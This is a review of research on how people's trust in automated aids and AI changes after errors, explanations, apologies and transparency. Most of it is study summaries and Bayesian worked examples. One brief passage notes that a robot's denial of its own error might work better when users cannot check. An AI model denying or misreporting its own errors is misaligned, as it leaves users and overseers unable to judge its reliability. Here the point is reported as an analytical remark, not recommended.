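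Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did not find the same pattern with generative AI in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

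More errors lowered the average bid, which was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected difficulty to have a clear effect, partly because two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, had found that people consider a system less accurate if it fails on tasks described as easy.

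The bids also show that the error rate itself mattered little. Someone indifferent to risk should bid 50 cents times the chance of success, so bids of 27 and 21 cents correspond to chances of 54% and 42%. The tool's success rate in the demonstration had fallen 40 points, from 90% to 50%, but the implied estimate fell by only 12 points. This may be partly because participants had to write their own prompts, and people who doubt their prompt-writing will bid low however good the tool is.

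Anthis and colleagues suggest that people mind an odd pattern of errors less if they can see the pattern. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, so a tool that failed only on simple ones was strange but fairly predictable. Familiarity with AI may matter too. In an exploratory analysis, the effect of difficulty seemed limited to people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, who may be the most likely to assume that machines and people find the same things hard. But easy errors still significantly lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them.

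### False alarms and misses

Either false alarms or misses could plausibly lower trust more. A false alarm is hard to overlook because it interrupts the user's work, and the user soon finds out that nothing was wrong. A miss may go unnoticed, but by the time someone discovers it, it has often already caused harm.

*Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) compared false alarms and misses in a simulated farm vehicle. For an hour, 120 people steered along a track while a collision-avoidance system watched for deer. They could check the system by pressing a key to see the view outside, but this took attention away from steering. The system made 11 errors in 240 events, so it was 95.4% accurate for everyone. For half the participants, ten of the errors were false alarms and one was a miss, and for the other half it was the reverse. Failing to catch an error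 had the same consequences for both types.

Sanchez expected false alarms to lower trust more than misses, but participants trusted the system less when it mostly missed deer. Their estimates of its reliability did not differ significantly between the two types of error.

The amount of checking may explain the difference in trust. The alarm was on in only about a quarter of the events. With the system prone to false alarms, participants learned to check the view only when the alarm sounded. With the system prone to misses, they had to keep checking while the alarm was silent, which was three quarters of the hour. A system that saves less work is less helpful, even if it makes the same number of errors.

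Other researchers have found that false alarms damage trust more, and some of the disagreement may come from how noticeable each type of error was. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made misses and false alarms equally noticeable in a simulated drone-monitoring task with 68 participants. Both types lowered trust by a similar amount, but participants complied with alarms more when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more when it was prone to false alarms. This is sensible because the alarms of a miss-prone aid are usually real, and the silence of an aid prone to false alarms usually means nothing is there.

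People do not always make this adjustment. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an experiment on sound warnings for drivers, participants ignored the warnings at both high and low reliability when the errors included false alarms. Some earlier simulator studies found that compliance stayed about the same regardless of the false alarm rate. In one of them, false alarms helped because drivers who had stopped listening to the system were less affected when it missed something critical.

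### Severity and timing

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied both the severity and the timing of errors. Their 364 participants imagined that they were either military operators looking for security threats or moderators protecting children on social media. Each saw an AI system classify 14 images. For most participants, the system made one error, always a false alarm, on the first image, the last image or one chosen at random. The rest saw no errors. A separate group of 117 people had already rated how severe each possible error would be.

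Average trust at the end, on a five-point scale, was 3.03 in the high-severity conditions and 3.27 in the low-severity ones. One participant said the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last.

Freel and colleagues found statistically significant differences between pairs of groups only in the military conditions. They concluded that late, severe errors do the most harm when the stakes are high, but the study doesn't establish that the military and social media settings differ, because it found no significant interaction between the setting and the other factors. Trust after a severe final error was 0.85 points lower than with no error in the military setting and 0.55 points lower on social media. The social media drop was not significant, but with 16 groups of about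 23 people each, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

A severe error shouldn't lower perceived reliability much, because it adds only one to the count of errors. It can reasonably lower trust, though, because the harm from one severe error can outweigh the benefit of many small successes. People don't always stop relying on a system after a severe failure. Freel and colleagues cite research by Parasuraman in which people kept relying on an engine-monitoring system after a simulated catastrophic failure.

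Some of the timing effect comes from the recency effect that Hutchinson and colleagues found in estimates made after every answer. An early error also leaves the system time to recover. One participant in Freel's study, who saw the tool misclassify the first image, said it went from bad to "surprisingly really good" as the correct answers accumulated.

Sanchez also varied when errors occurred, over a much longer session. Some participants saw all 11 errors in the first half hour, some in the second half hour, and some throughout. Trust was lowest when the errors came in the second half. Participants aged 65 to 75 also gave their lowest estimates of reliability then. For younger participants, timing affected trust but not estimates of reliability.

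The older participants may not have been making a mistake. Over the last half hour, the system that erred late was right in 109 of 120 events, or 91%, while the one that had erred early made no errors. A lower estimate for the system that erred late is therefore a good measure of its current reliability, though not of its reliability over the whole hour. Sanchez also suggests that half an hour of flawless performance raised expectations and made the later errors more of a shock. In a study of robots by Rossi and colleagues, however, severe errors did more damage at the start of an interaction than at the end.

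### The claim that people expect machines to be perfect

Surprise is also part of the best-known explanation of why people reject good automated advice. According to this explanation, people expect machines to be perfect or nearly so, but know that humans make mistakes. An error is therefore more surprising from a machine, and lowers confidence in it more than the same error would lower confidence in a person. As a result, people choose a worse human over a better machine.

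The "perfect automation schema" is researchers' term for the expectation that automation will perform almost perfectly. According to *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, it leads people to see any error as a sign that the whole system is inadequate, whereas they tend to blame a human's error on circumstances. Dreslin and Baweja, in *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, add a motive unrelated to this expectation: blaming a machine may make people feel less guilty about a bad outcome.

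The main evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In three of them, participants predicted how well MBA students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Participants then bet money on either the model's next forecasts or a human's. Before betting, some groups saw 10 or 15 earlier forecasts by the model, the human or both, along with the true answers, and one group saw none. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was somebody else.

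The model always predicted better than humans, who made 15% to 29% more error in predicting students' success and 90% to 97% more in ranking states. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Seeing the human's results did not significantly reduce bets on the human. The last state-ranking experiment, with 1,036 participants, directly replicated the one before it.

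Across the five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better. In three of the four relevant comparisons, even these people were significantly less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen it perform. Dietvorst and colleagues called this reluctance "algorithm aversion".

### Testing the steps of the argument

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants how often each forecaster would be right, so it is possible to check the first two steps. "Right" meant within five percentiles of a student's true position, or exactly the right rank for a state:

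| Task and forecaster | Estimate by people who saw no results | Estimate by people who saw this forecaster's results | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students: model | 47% | 28% | 18% |
| Students: participant | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| States: model | 61% | 30% | 12% |
| States: participant | 33% | 17% | 4% |
| Students: model | 53% | 38% | 18% |
| Students: another person | 45% | 37% | 14% |

People expected more from the model than from a human, consistent with the first step. But they were far from expecting perfection, and their expectations of humans were also far too high. Dreslin and Baweja review a smaller study by Yu and colleagues, in which thirty people checked drinking glasses with the help of an automated monitor. Their trust in the monitor began below its real accuracy and rose toward that level with use.

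Estimates for the model fell further after people saw the results, but they also started further from the truth. One way to allow for this is to compare how much of the gap between the first estimate and the truth closed. In the three experiments, the gap closed by 64%, 62% and 44% for the model, and by 42%, 57% and 27% for the human. People therefore seem to have learned somewhat more from the model's errors, even after allowing for their higher expectations of it, although the difference was small in ranking states. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different groups of people.

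All the estimates in the table were too high, and seeing errors brought them closer to the truth, so algorithm aversion was not a result of people underestimating the model. But their choices got worse. In the first experiment, people who had seen both sets of results expected the model to be right 37% of the time and themselves to be right 32% of the time, yet people who had seen the model perform usually bet on the human. When participants were equally confident in the two, most chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model's errors.

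In Dietvorst and colleagues' research, every group thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. This rules out one explanation they considered, that people choose humans because they want a chance of a perfect forecast and think only a human can provide it. Among people in the replication who thought the model would make more perfect predictions than they would, 55% of those who had seen its results bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not, a real but modest effect.

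People may also forgive human errors sooner because they expect humans to improve. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If that were true, forgiving humans sooner would be reasonable, because a human's past errors would be less predictive of future ones. But the ability to learn could not have helped in these experiments, since participants got no feedback during the forecasts they bet on. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* cites later work which found that people reacted differently to an algorithm after a demonstration that it could learn, and that having a little control over an imperfect algorithm made people more willing to use it.

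### Evidence that people prefer algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This finding and algorithm aversion mostly concern different situations, so they conflict less than they appear to. Logg and colleagues describe the earlier result as one about people who have seen an algorithm err. In Dietvorst's experiments too, people who had seen no results were more confident in the model than in the human.

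Two large reviews support the view that aversion to AI depends on the situation. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion among consumers, of 0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI about 56% of the time. The size of the aversion varied with the field and with the label researchers gave the AI, and Zehnle and colleagues argue that the aversion is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

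The other review covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Its co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the task calls for personal treatment. That would explain why people want a computer to forecast sales but a doctor to recommend an operation.

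Both reviews mainly examine which adviser people prefer. Their findings are evidence against the idea that people dislike algorithms in general, but the reviews barely test the second step of the argument, that people lose more trust after a machine's error than after a person's.

In newer experiments, how averse people seem to algorithms depends heavily on the measure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, with rejection rates of about 45%. The researchers counted every such rejection as algorithm aversion, but people often reject correct advice from other people too, so the figure may partly reflect confidence in their own judgment. In an experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*,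 people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human but agreed with both equally often. They seem to have wanted more evidence before deciding whether to accept the algorithm's advice.

People often expect more of a machine than of a person, though they don't generally expect perfection. Many prefer the machine until they see it fail, which can put them off more than its record justifies.

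### When one error should change the estimate

A sharp loss of trust after a single error can be reasonable if the error suggests that something has broken, rather than being one that a sound system makes occasionally.

Suppose the pipe factory installs an update to the weld program overnight, and one update in 20 introduces a fault. In 1,000 welds, a sound program makes 49 errors: 48 on welds that are hard to judge and one on an obvious weld, which any inspector could judge at a glance. A faulty program makes the same 48 errors on hard welds but gets 152 obvious ones wrong, so it is right 80% of the time instead of 95.1%. The next morning, the inspector sees an error on the first weld. By Bayes' rule:

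odds of a fault after the error = odds before × P(this error given a fault) / P(this error given a sound program)

The odds before the error are 1 to 19. The second factor, called the likelihood ratio, depends on what kind of error it was:

| What the inspector sees | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fault | Expected reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | | 5% | 94.3% |
| An error on a hard weld | 48/48 = 1 | 5% | 94.3% |
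| An error of unknown kind | 200/49 ≈ 4.1 | 18% | 92.4% |
| An error on an obvious weld | 152/1 = 152 | 89% | 81.7% |

The expected reliability is the average of 95.1% and 80%, weighted by the chances that the program is sound or faulty. An error on a hard weld should not change the inspector's estimate, because sound and faulty programs make such errors equally often. An obvious error should lower it by almost 13 percentage points. Someone who updated by the same amount after every error would react too much to errors on hard welds and too little to obvious ones.

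This partly justifies reacting strongly to easy errors. But the fault in this example doesn't affect hard welds, so the inspector should stop trusting the program on obvious welds and keep using it as before on hard ones. The participants in the target-detection experiments carried their distrust over to the difficult trials, which makes sense if the cause of the easy errors also affects difficult cases. A dirty lens would cause errors on both kinds of weld, while a mistake in one rule might affect only one kind.

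The conclusion also depends on how common faults are. If only one update in 1,000 introduced a fault, the same obvious error would raise the chance of a fault to about 13%, and the program would probably still be sound. People who don't know how a system is built or updated have little basis for judging whether the rate is 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000, so two reasonable people can react very differently to the same error.

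If the program was either sound or faulty from the start, one obvious error and 13 correct answers give a 46% chance of a fault, whether the error comes first or last. But if a fault can begin at any moment, an error on the last weld is more worrying because it may be the first sign of a new fault, whereas 13 correct answers after an early error suggest that the error did not mark the start of one. The stronger reaction to late errors in Freel's study would be reasonable for a system that can break during use, though participants had no indication that this one could.

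One can also argue that a machine's errors should be taken more seriously than a person's. A tired inspector who misjudges one weld may judge a similar one correctly, but a program that always gives the same output for the same photograph will repeat its error whenever it is given that photograph, as will every other copy of the program. One error can therefore reveal a whole class of errors. This argument is weaker for systems whose outputs vary from run to run, and it doesn't justify the choices participants made in Dietvorst's experiments. They had no reason to suspect a fault, and those who saw both sets of results could compare them directly 10 or 15 times, with the model doing better in most cases.

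An inspector who sees an obvious error can often tell whether the program is faulty by testing it on other obvious welds. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 welds are obvious. A faulty program gets about 17% of those wrong, so it has only a 2.5% chance of marking 20 of them correctly in a row. If the program passes this test, the chance that it is faulty falls from 89% to about 17%.

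## What explaining or acknowledging an error does

Many users can't check for themselves whether a system is faulty, as an inspector can by testing the weld program on 20 obvious welds. They have to judge an error partly by what the system or its maker tells them about it. They may get an explanation, an apology, a promise or news that someone has fixed the cause, or they may hear nothing. Researchers have mostly asked which message restores the most trust, but that message may not give people the most accurate estimate of the system's reliability.

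### Giving a reason for errors

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which Cameron University students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain. An automated aid also judged whether a soldier was there. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they knew why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased both trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

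Earlier experiments with the same task, described in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), had found severe disuse of the aid. Students viewed 200 slides for about three quarters of a second each and gave their own answer before seeing the aid's. They then chose whether their own decisions or the aid's would count in ten randomly chosen trials, with each correct decision earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own decisions. In one experiment, 23% of participants justified this choice by writing that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

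When students in a separate experiment saw the aid's answer first, over-reliance seemed to be the bigger problem. They were wrong on 27% of the slides that the aid got wrong and 13% of those it got right, although the slides it got wrong may also have been harder for people.

The 2003 studies tested whether giving students a reason for the aid's errors would reduce their distrust. The reason they heard was that the shading of a tree can look like a human figure. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanations, some aids made half as many errors as the students and others made twice as many, and students rated the aid before and after the trials.

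It makes sense that this helped the good aids. Someone who sees an aid report a soldier where there is only a tree can't tell whether the aid is broken. If shading can look like a person, a sound aid will sometimes make this mistake. In the weld example, an obvious error lowered the program's expected reliability to 81.7% because it was probably a sign of a fault. If the maker investigates and shows that the program is sound, the inspector should raise her estimate to 95.1%. If the maker finds a fault, she should lower it to 80%.

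The explanation about trees could not lower an estimate in this way, because it applied equally well to good and bad aids and so gave students no information about which kind they had. It made the errors easier to understand without indicating how common they were. Its effect resembles adding 20 points to every estimate, which helps people who underestimate a good system and harms people who already overestimate a bad one.

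The harm from an explanation can be larger than the benefit. Suppose a student is wrong on 20% of slides. Under the coupon scheme, she would earn $4.00 on average from her own decisions, $4.50 from an aid with half her error rate and $3.00 from an aid with twice her error rate. Switching to the worse aid would lose her $1.00 on average, twice what she would gain by switching to the better one. If an explanation persuades the same share of students to switch whether their aid is good or bad, it does more harm than good when over a third of the aids are bad.

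Explaining why a system makes errors is more useful if it helps people tell which outputs are likely to be wrong. For example, an inspector who knows that glare causes errors can be warier of outputs when there is glare. In the soldier task, the slide disappeared in under a second, so the students had little chance to look at the trees again. Telling people about a system's record can also help. Dzindolet and colleagues cite work by Bliss and colleagues in which publicizing an alarm's trustworthiness made people less likely to ignore it after false alarms.

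### Showing a robot's reasoning

In another experiment, transparency made little difference. In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020), participants watched a simulated squad of soldiers that included an autonomous robot, while also looking out for targets. The researchers varied the robot's reliability and how much of its reasoning it showed, and every participant saw all four combinations. The robot was right either 67% or 100% of the time, according to Short (2026) in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*.

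The robot's errors had a large and lasting effect on how reliable participants expected it to be in future. Neither its reliability nor its transparency changed how well participants found targets, how heavy their workload felt or how well they understood the situation. The title of the U.S. Army's public account of the study, *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, is suitably cautious.

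Participants also became less confident in their own assessments of the robot's reliability after it made errors, as an ideal learner would. The Bayesian model from the vessel experiments, with a starting belief worth one correct answer and one error, estimates reliability at 97% after 30 correct answers in a row, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. After 20 correct answers and 10 errors, it estimates 66%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Both estimates are based on 30 answers, but the second is less certain because a rate near the middle of the scale is harder to estimate precisely than one near the top.

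These results are compatible with those of the soldier studies because the participants received different information. Dzindolet's students heard why the aid might fail, whereas Wright's participants saw information about the robot's reasoning in general, which need not explain a mistake. If that reasoning was plainly wrong, seeing it could even confirm that the robot had misjudged the situation.

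A display of reasoning accompanies the robot's actions as they happen, whereas knowing about a limitation can make past errors seem less alarming and future ones less surprising.

The two projects also measured different things. Dzindolet and colleagues measured trust in the aid and reliance on it. In Wright's study, the participants' own task was to find targets, so the clearest effects were on their opinions of the robot. People should rate a robot that is wrong a third of the time as much less reliable than one that is always right. If transparency had removed that difference in ratings, it would have made people's judgments worse.

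The design may have hidden a benefit of transparency. Every participant saw all four versions, so errors in one session could have had a lasting effect, lowering ratings of the robot in later sessions and making differences between the versions harder to detect.

### Warning people before a malfunction

A warning can make the next error less surprising, though it can't change what people conclude from errors they have already seen. In a driving-simulator experiment with 47 people, a self-driving car malfunctioned on a motorway for about half of them. The car gave visual and audible signals, slowed down and stopped at the roadside. Some drivers had heard in advance that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and had experienced a malfunction in a practice drive. The others knew only that the car would go into a safe mode if something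 went wrong.

The drivers rated their trust throughout on a seven-point scale:

| Drivers who had a malfunction | Before it | Just after it | After more driving | End of the drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 without the warning | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| 12 with the warning | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

Trust fell and then recovered in the group that was not warned, and barely changed in the group that was. Warning people about the weakness did not significantly lower their trust before the drive. In an earlier experiment with 31 people, trust also fell from 5.69 to 5.06 after an unexplained malfunction, then rose to 5.74.

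The evidence that the warning made the difference is weaker than it appears from the table. The dip was statistically significant in one group and not in the other, but the analysis did not test whether the two dips differed. Among warned people who had no malfunction, trust fell by 0.12 at the same point in the drive, slightly more than among warned people who did. The questionnaire was longer at that point, which may have made people more critical. The warned drivers had also practiced with a malfunction, so experiencing the car stop safely may have mattered more than the explanation.

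By the end of the drive, both groups trusted the car about equally. A single harmless malfunction seems to do little lasting damage to trust if the system then works well, with or without an explanation. The experiment doesn't show whether either group trusted the car the right amount, because a simulated car with one scheduled malfunction has no obvious failure rate to compare their trust with.

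### Noisy environments and faulty algorithms

A system can make an error because its task is unpredictable or because it does the task badly. Short studied both causes in two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, who had to decide whether to close a school because of snow. The right decision was to close it if at least six inches fell. An automated forecast led to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time, and some participants also saw the raw data behind it. A forecast counted as an error only if it led to the wrong decision, so a forecast of four inches was an error if six fell, but a forecast of three was not if five fell.

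In the first experiment, the forecast was wrong because snowfall is hard to predict, and it matched the raw data. In the second, the algorithm miscalculated, so the forecast did not match the raw data and an attentive participant could notice the mismatch. Short suggests that people may forgive the first kind of error more easily. This remains a hypothesis, and any comparison of the two kinds is between separate experiments with different participants.

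Higher reliability increased trust, reliance and accuracy, although trust was high in all conditions. The raw data tended to help most when the forecast was less reliable. Participants relied on highly reliable forecasts less than they should have, as people often do with other decision aids.

People arguably should not consider a forecast more reliable just because its errors are forgivable. If it leads to the wrong decision 30% of the time, it will keep doing so whether the errors come from the weather or the algorithm. But the cause affects what users can do about the errors. When the algorithm miscalculates, a user who checks the raw data might catch half of the errors. If they reject no correct forecasts, 85% of the final decisions will be right instead of 70%. Checking doesn't help when the weather is unpredictable and the data agree with the forecast. Switching to another forecaster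 may not help either, because the weather would be just as unpredictable.

Short also summarizes an analysis by Sargent and colleagues that combined many experiments on transparency and separated routine work from times when the automation failed:

| Effect of more transparency | Routine work | Automation failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Reliance | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| People's error rate | −1.02 | −0.44 |

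During failures, transparency increased reliance much more than it did in routine work, but reduced errors less. People still made fewer errors overall with transparency, so at least some of the extra reliance was probably justified. A failing system can still do parts of a task well, and transparency may help people tell which parts. Some of the extra reliance may still have been misplaced, since Dzindolet's results suggest that people might follow bad advice because it comes with an explanation.

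### Apologies, denials and promises

Research on trust repair often compares explanations with apologies, denials and promises. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes the results as mixed. In experiments by Esterwood and Robert, a robot made repeated errors, and none of these messages restored trust to its original level, perhaps because the next error came too soon. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises all stop working as errors accumulate. This is reasonable, because after several errors people can judge the robot by its record instead of relying mostly on the message.

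Findings on whether a robot should take the blame seem to conflict, but they are compatible because the studies compared different things. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites experiments in which apologies that accepted responsibility restored more trust than denials and worked fairly well across different kinds of failure. *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation study by Bai and Chen that compared explanations with each other. The most effective explanation blamed outside factors, and the least effective blamed a lack of integrity. Admitting a lack of integrity casts doubt on everything the robot does, including the explanation, while an outside cause doesn't call its competence or honesty into question.

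Blaming an error on outside factors may restore trust without making the estimate of reliability more accurate. Errors with outside causes still lower measured reliability if those causes are part of normal use. If glare from the factory's lamps makes the weld program miss cracks, the inspector will get the same number of wrong marks whether she blames the lamps or the program. She should raise her estimate only if the glare was unusual or someone has moved the lamps.

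*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that a denial can leave trust lower than no message at all. A user who knows that the robot has erred has a second reason to distrust it after a denial, because it is either dishonest or unable to recognize its own mistakes. A denial might work better when the user can't check. The physicians in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment never saw the correct diagnoses, so they could easily have believed a system that insisted it was right.

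Promises are risky because people can see when the robot breaks them. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites research in which trust fell more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler messages. Surprise may explain part of this difference. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.10, an error lowers an estimate of 0.80 by 8 percentage points. If a promise had raised the estimate to 0.95, the same error would lower it by 9.5 points but still leave it higher than it would have been without the promise. Surprise alone therefore can't explain why a broken promise would leave trust lower than no promise. People may also conclude that the robot's statements about itself are worthless.

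The response an error calls for also depends on its severity. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review of psychological theories about people and computers, cites work by Kox and colleagues as evidence that apologies and explanations are enough after minor errors, while severe ones require compensation and commitments with clear deadlines. Compensation makes up for some of the harm but does not make the system more reliable. It can reasonably make someone more willing to depend on the system, but it should not raise their estimate of how often the system is right.

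In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people compared rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. They generally preferred explanatory apologies, but disagreed about which kind was appropriate after a chatbot made something up (a hallucination). The study had no condition without an apology, so it can't show whether apologizing helps.

Each of those apologies came after the user had pointed out a mistake. An apology at that point can be weak evidence that the system recognizes its errors, because a chatbot that apologizes after every complaint will also apologize when it was right. By Bayes' rule, an apology from such a chatbot should not change the user's estimate.

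A system can also disclose its weaknesses before it makes an error. Mehrotra and colleagues tested explanations that emphasized honesty, transparency or fairness in a system that estimates the calories in food. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) summarizes the results and reports that explanations that were fair about bias raised trust scores the most. Admitting possible bias seems to make a system look more honest, whereas blaming a failure on a lack of integrity makes it look less honest. But higher trust isn't necessarily more accurate, and someone who learns that calorie estimates may be biased has a reason to rely on them less for the affected foods.

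Even when a message restores trust, it may not change what people do. In experiments by Lee and Moray, described by Dzindolet and colleagues in 2001, participants ran a simulated juice plant for two hours a day over three days and could operate each part by hand or automatically. They rarely changed the setting within a session, even after a failure. When behavior does change, the change isn't always an improvement. *When Robots Say No* cites a simulated emergency in which the timing of a message meant to restore trust affected how many people followed a robot out of a building. The robot had already failed once, so it wasn't clearly better for more people to follow it.

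### Unexplained, unacknowledged and uncorrected errors

The studies above often combine three things that can go wrong after an error. An error is unexplained if users don't learn its cause. It is unacknowledged if neither the system nor the people responsible for the system tell users that the error happened. It is uncorrected if the cause remains, so the same error can happen again.

A company can correct an error without acknowledging or explaining it. It can also apologize before it knows the cause, or explain a limitation it can't remove, as with the tree shading. When companies report publicly on degraded models, they usually acknowledge, explain and correct the error together, so users' reactions can't show which of the three mattered.

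*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) has good examples of how experiments combine them. When a robot took a package to the wrong room, it could respond in one of four ways:

| Response | Acknowledges the error | Explains it | Corrects the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short explanation: it mixed up the room numbers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long explanation: its cameras had a smudge, and a staff member has cleaned the lens | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to the robot |
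| Apology and promise | Yes | No | Promises that it won't happen again |
| Denial | No | No | No |

If people trusted the robot more after the long explanation than after the short one, the reason could be the extra detail, the different cause or the clean lens. If they preferred either explanation to the denial, they might only have wanted the robot to admit its mistake.

The other experiments have similar problems. Explaining why an aid might err also acknowledges that it errs, so the soldier studies could not fully separate the effects of explanation and acknowledgment. The driving simulator study is a better test of explanation alone because the car signaled every malfunction, but only the warned group had a practice drive, which could also have affected the results.

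A cleaner experiment would vary whether the error is acknowledged, explained and fixed. Participants could hear nothing, an acknowledgment, or an acknowledgment with a cause, since it is hardly possible to explain an error without acknowledging it. The researchers would fix the fault for half of each group, which makes six conditions. They would then need to measure perceived reliability as a percentage, before and after participants had seen the system run again.

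Explanations and acknowledgments should affect a person's estimate of reliability differently. An explanation can help her decide whether an error was a sign of a fault, while the acknowledgment of errors affects how much she can infer when none is reported. Suppose the maker of the weld program reviews all its marks and promptly reports 80% of the wrong ones, with no false reports. Of the 49 errors in 1,000 welds, about 39 are reported. The other ten are among the 961 marks without a report, so each of those marks has about a 1% chance of being wrong. If the maker reports nothing, the chance is 4.9%. Reports need to be prompt because people may act on a wrong output before they hear about it.

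A correction, unlike an explanation or an acknowledgment, changes the measured reliability. Suppose the maker says that an update has raised the program's accuracy on unusual welds from 60% to 80%, which would raise its overall reliability from 95.1% to 97.1%. Unlike an apology, this claim gives the inspector a specific prediction to check. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the update worked, she should expect 70% accuracy on unusual welds. If the program then gets 16 of the next 20 unusual welds right, the chance that the update worked rises to about 86%.

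If the maker installs the same update without announcing it, she has to learn about the improvement from experience. If her estimate for unusual welds starts at 60% and her learning rate is 0.03, it would on average be only about 69% after 20 unusual welds. Since unusual welds are a tenth of the work, she would have inspected about 200 welds by then.

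## When transparency improves judgment and when it only raises confidence

Explanations and apologies usually come after an error. A system can also show how it reached each output before anyone knows whether the output is right. According to Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, this was meant to help users trust AI to the right degree, which was the main goal of a program on explainable AI that the US defense research agency DARPA began in 2016. The usual argument has four steps:

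1. Transparency shows people how a system reaches its outputs.
2. People who see this come to understand the system.
3. People who understand the system can tell when it is likely to be wrong.
4. Their perceived reliability therefore moves toward measured reliability, and they accept good outputs and reject bad ones.

Any of these steps can fail. An explanation can misdescribe the system, and people can think they understand it when they don't. Even people who do understand it may not check its outputs.

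### What better judgment would look like

Suppose the weld program highlights the part of the photograph that led to each mark. On unusual welds, the program is right 60% of the time. The inspector finds the highlight convincing for 90% of the right marks and 30% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule:

P(right given a convincing highlight) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 82%

P(right given an unconvincing highlight) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 18%

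If she reverses every mark that has an unconvincing highlight, 82 of every 100 unusual welds end up with the right mark instead of 60. Her average estimate of the program's reliability on these welds should stay at 60%, because the highlights don't make the program more reliable.

If the highlights are just as convincing for wrong marks as for right ones, they don't help her tell the two apart, and she should estimate 60% for every weld. If she still estimates 82% whenever a highlight convinces her, her average estimate rises to about 75%, and she follows more wrong marks.

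A useful explanation makes people more confident in right outputs and less confident in wrong ones, while a merely persuasive one makes them more confident in both. Researchers can't tell the two apart from average trust, so they have to measure how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

### Explanations that misdescribe the system

Afroogh and colleagues doubt that most explanations of complex models show how the models work. These explanations usually come from a second, simpler model, or from estimates of which inputs mattered most. If the simpler model matched the original exactly, people could use it instead. It must therefore differ somewhere, and users can't tell where. The mismatch tends to be worst in close cases, near the boundary between one answer and another, where people most need help. A faithful explanation would avoid this problem but would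 be too complicated for most people to follow.

In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, a biased AI system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognize the bias.

Afroogh and colleagues prefer expert verification of a system's outputs to explanations of how it works. They compare this to acetaminophen, which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. Testing can establish a system's measured reliability without any explanation. But an inspector who knows that the program gets 60% of unusual welds right still doesn't know which ones, and an explanation might help her tell.

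This criticism applies to explanations added afterward to opaque models. It doesn't apply to systems simple enough to show their actual calculations, and some of the best evidence for transparency comes from such systems.

### Feeling that one understands

People can feel that they understand a system better without getting better at spotting its errors. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated how well six job applicants suited a position. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's rating from 0% to 100%. Three of the ratings were accurate and three were 40% too low.

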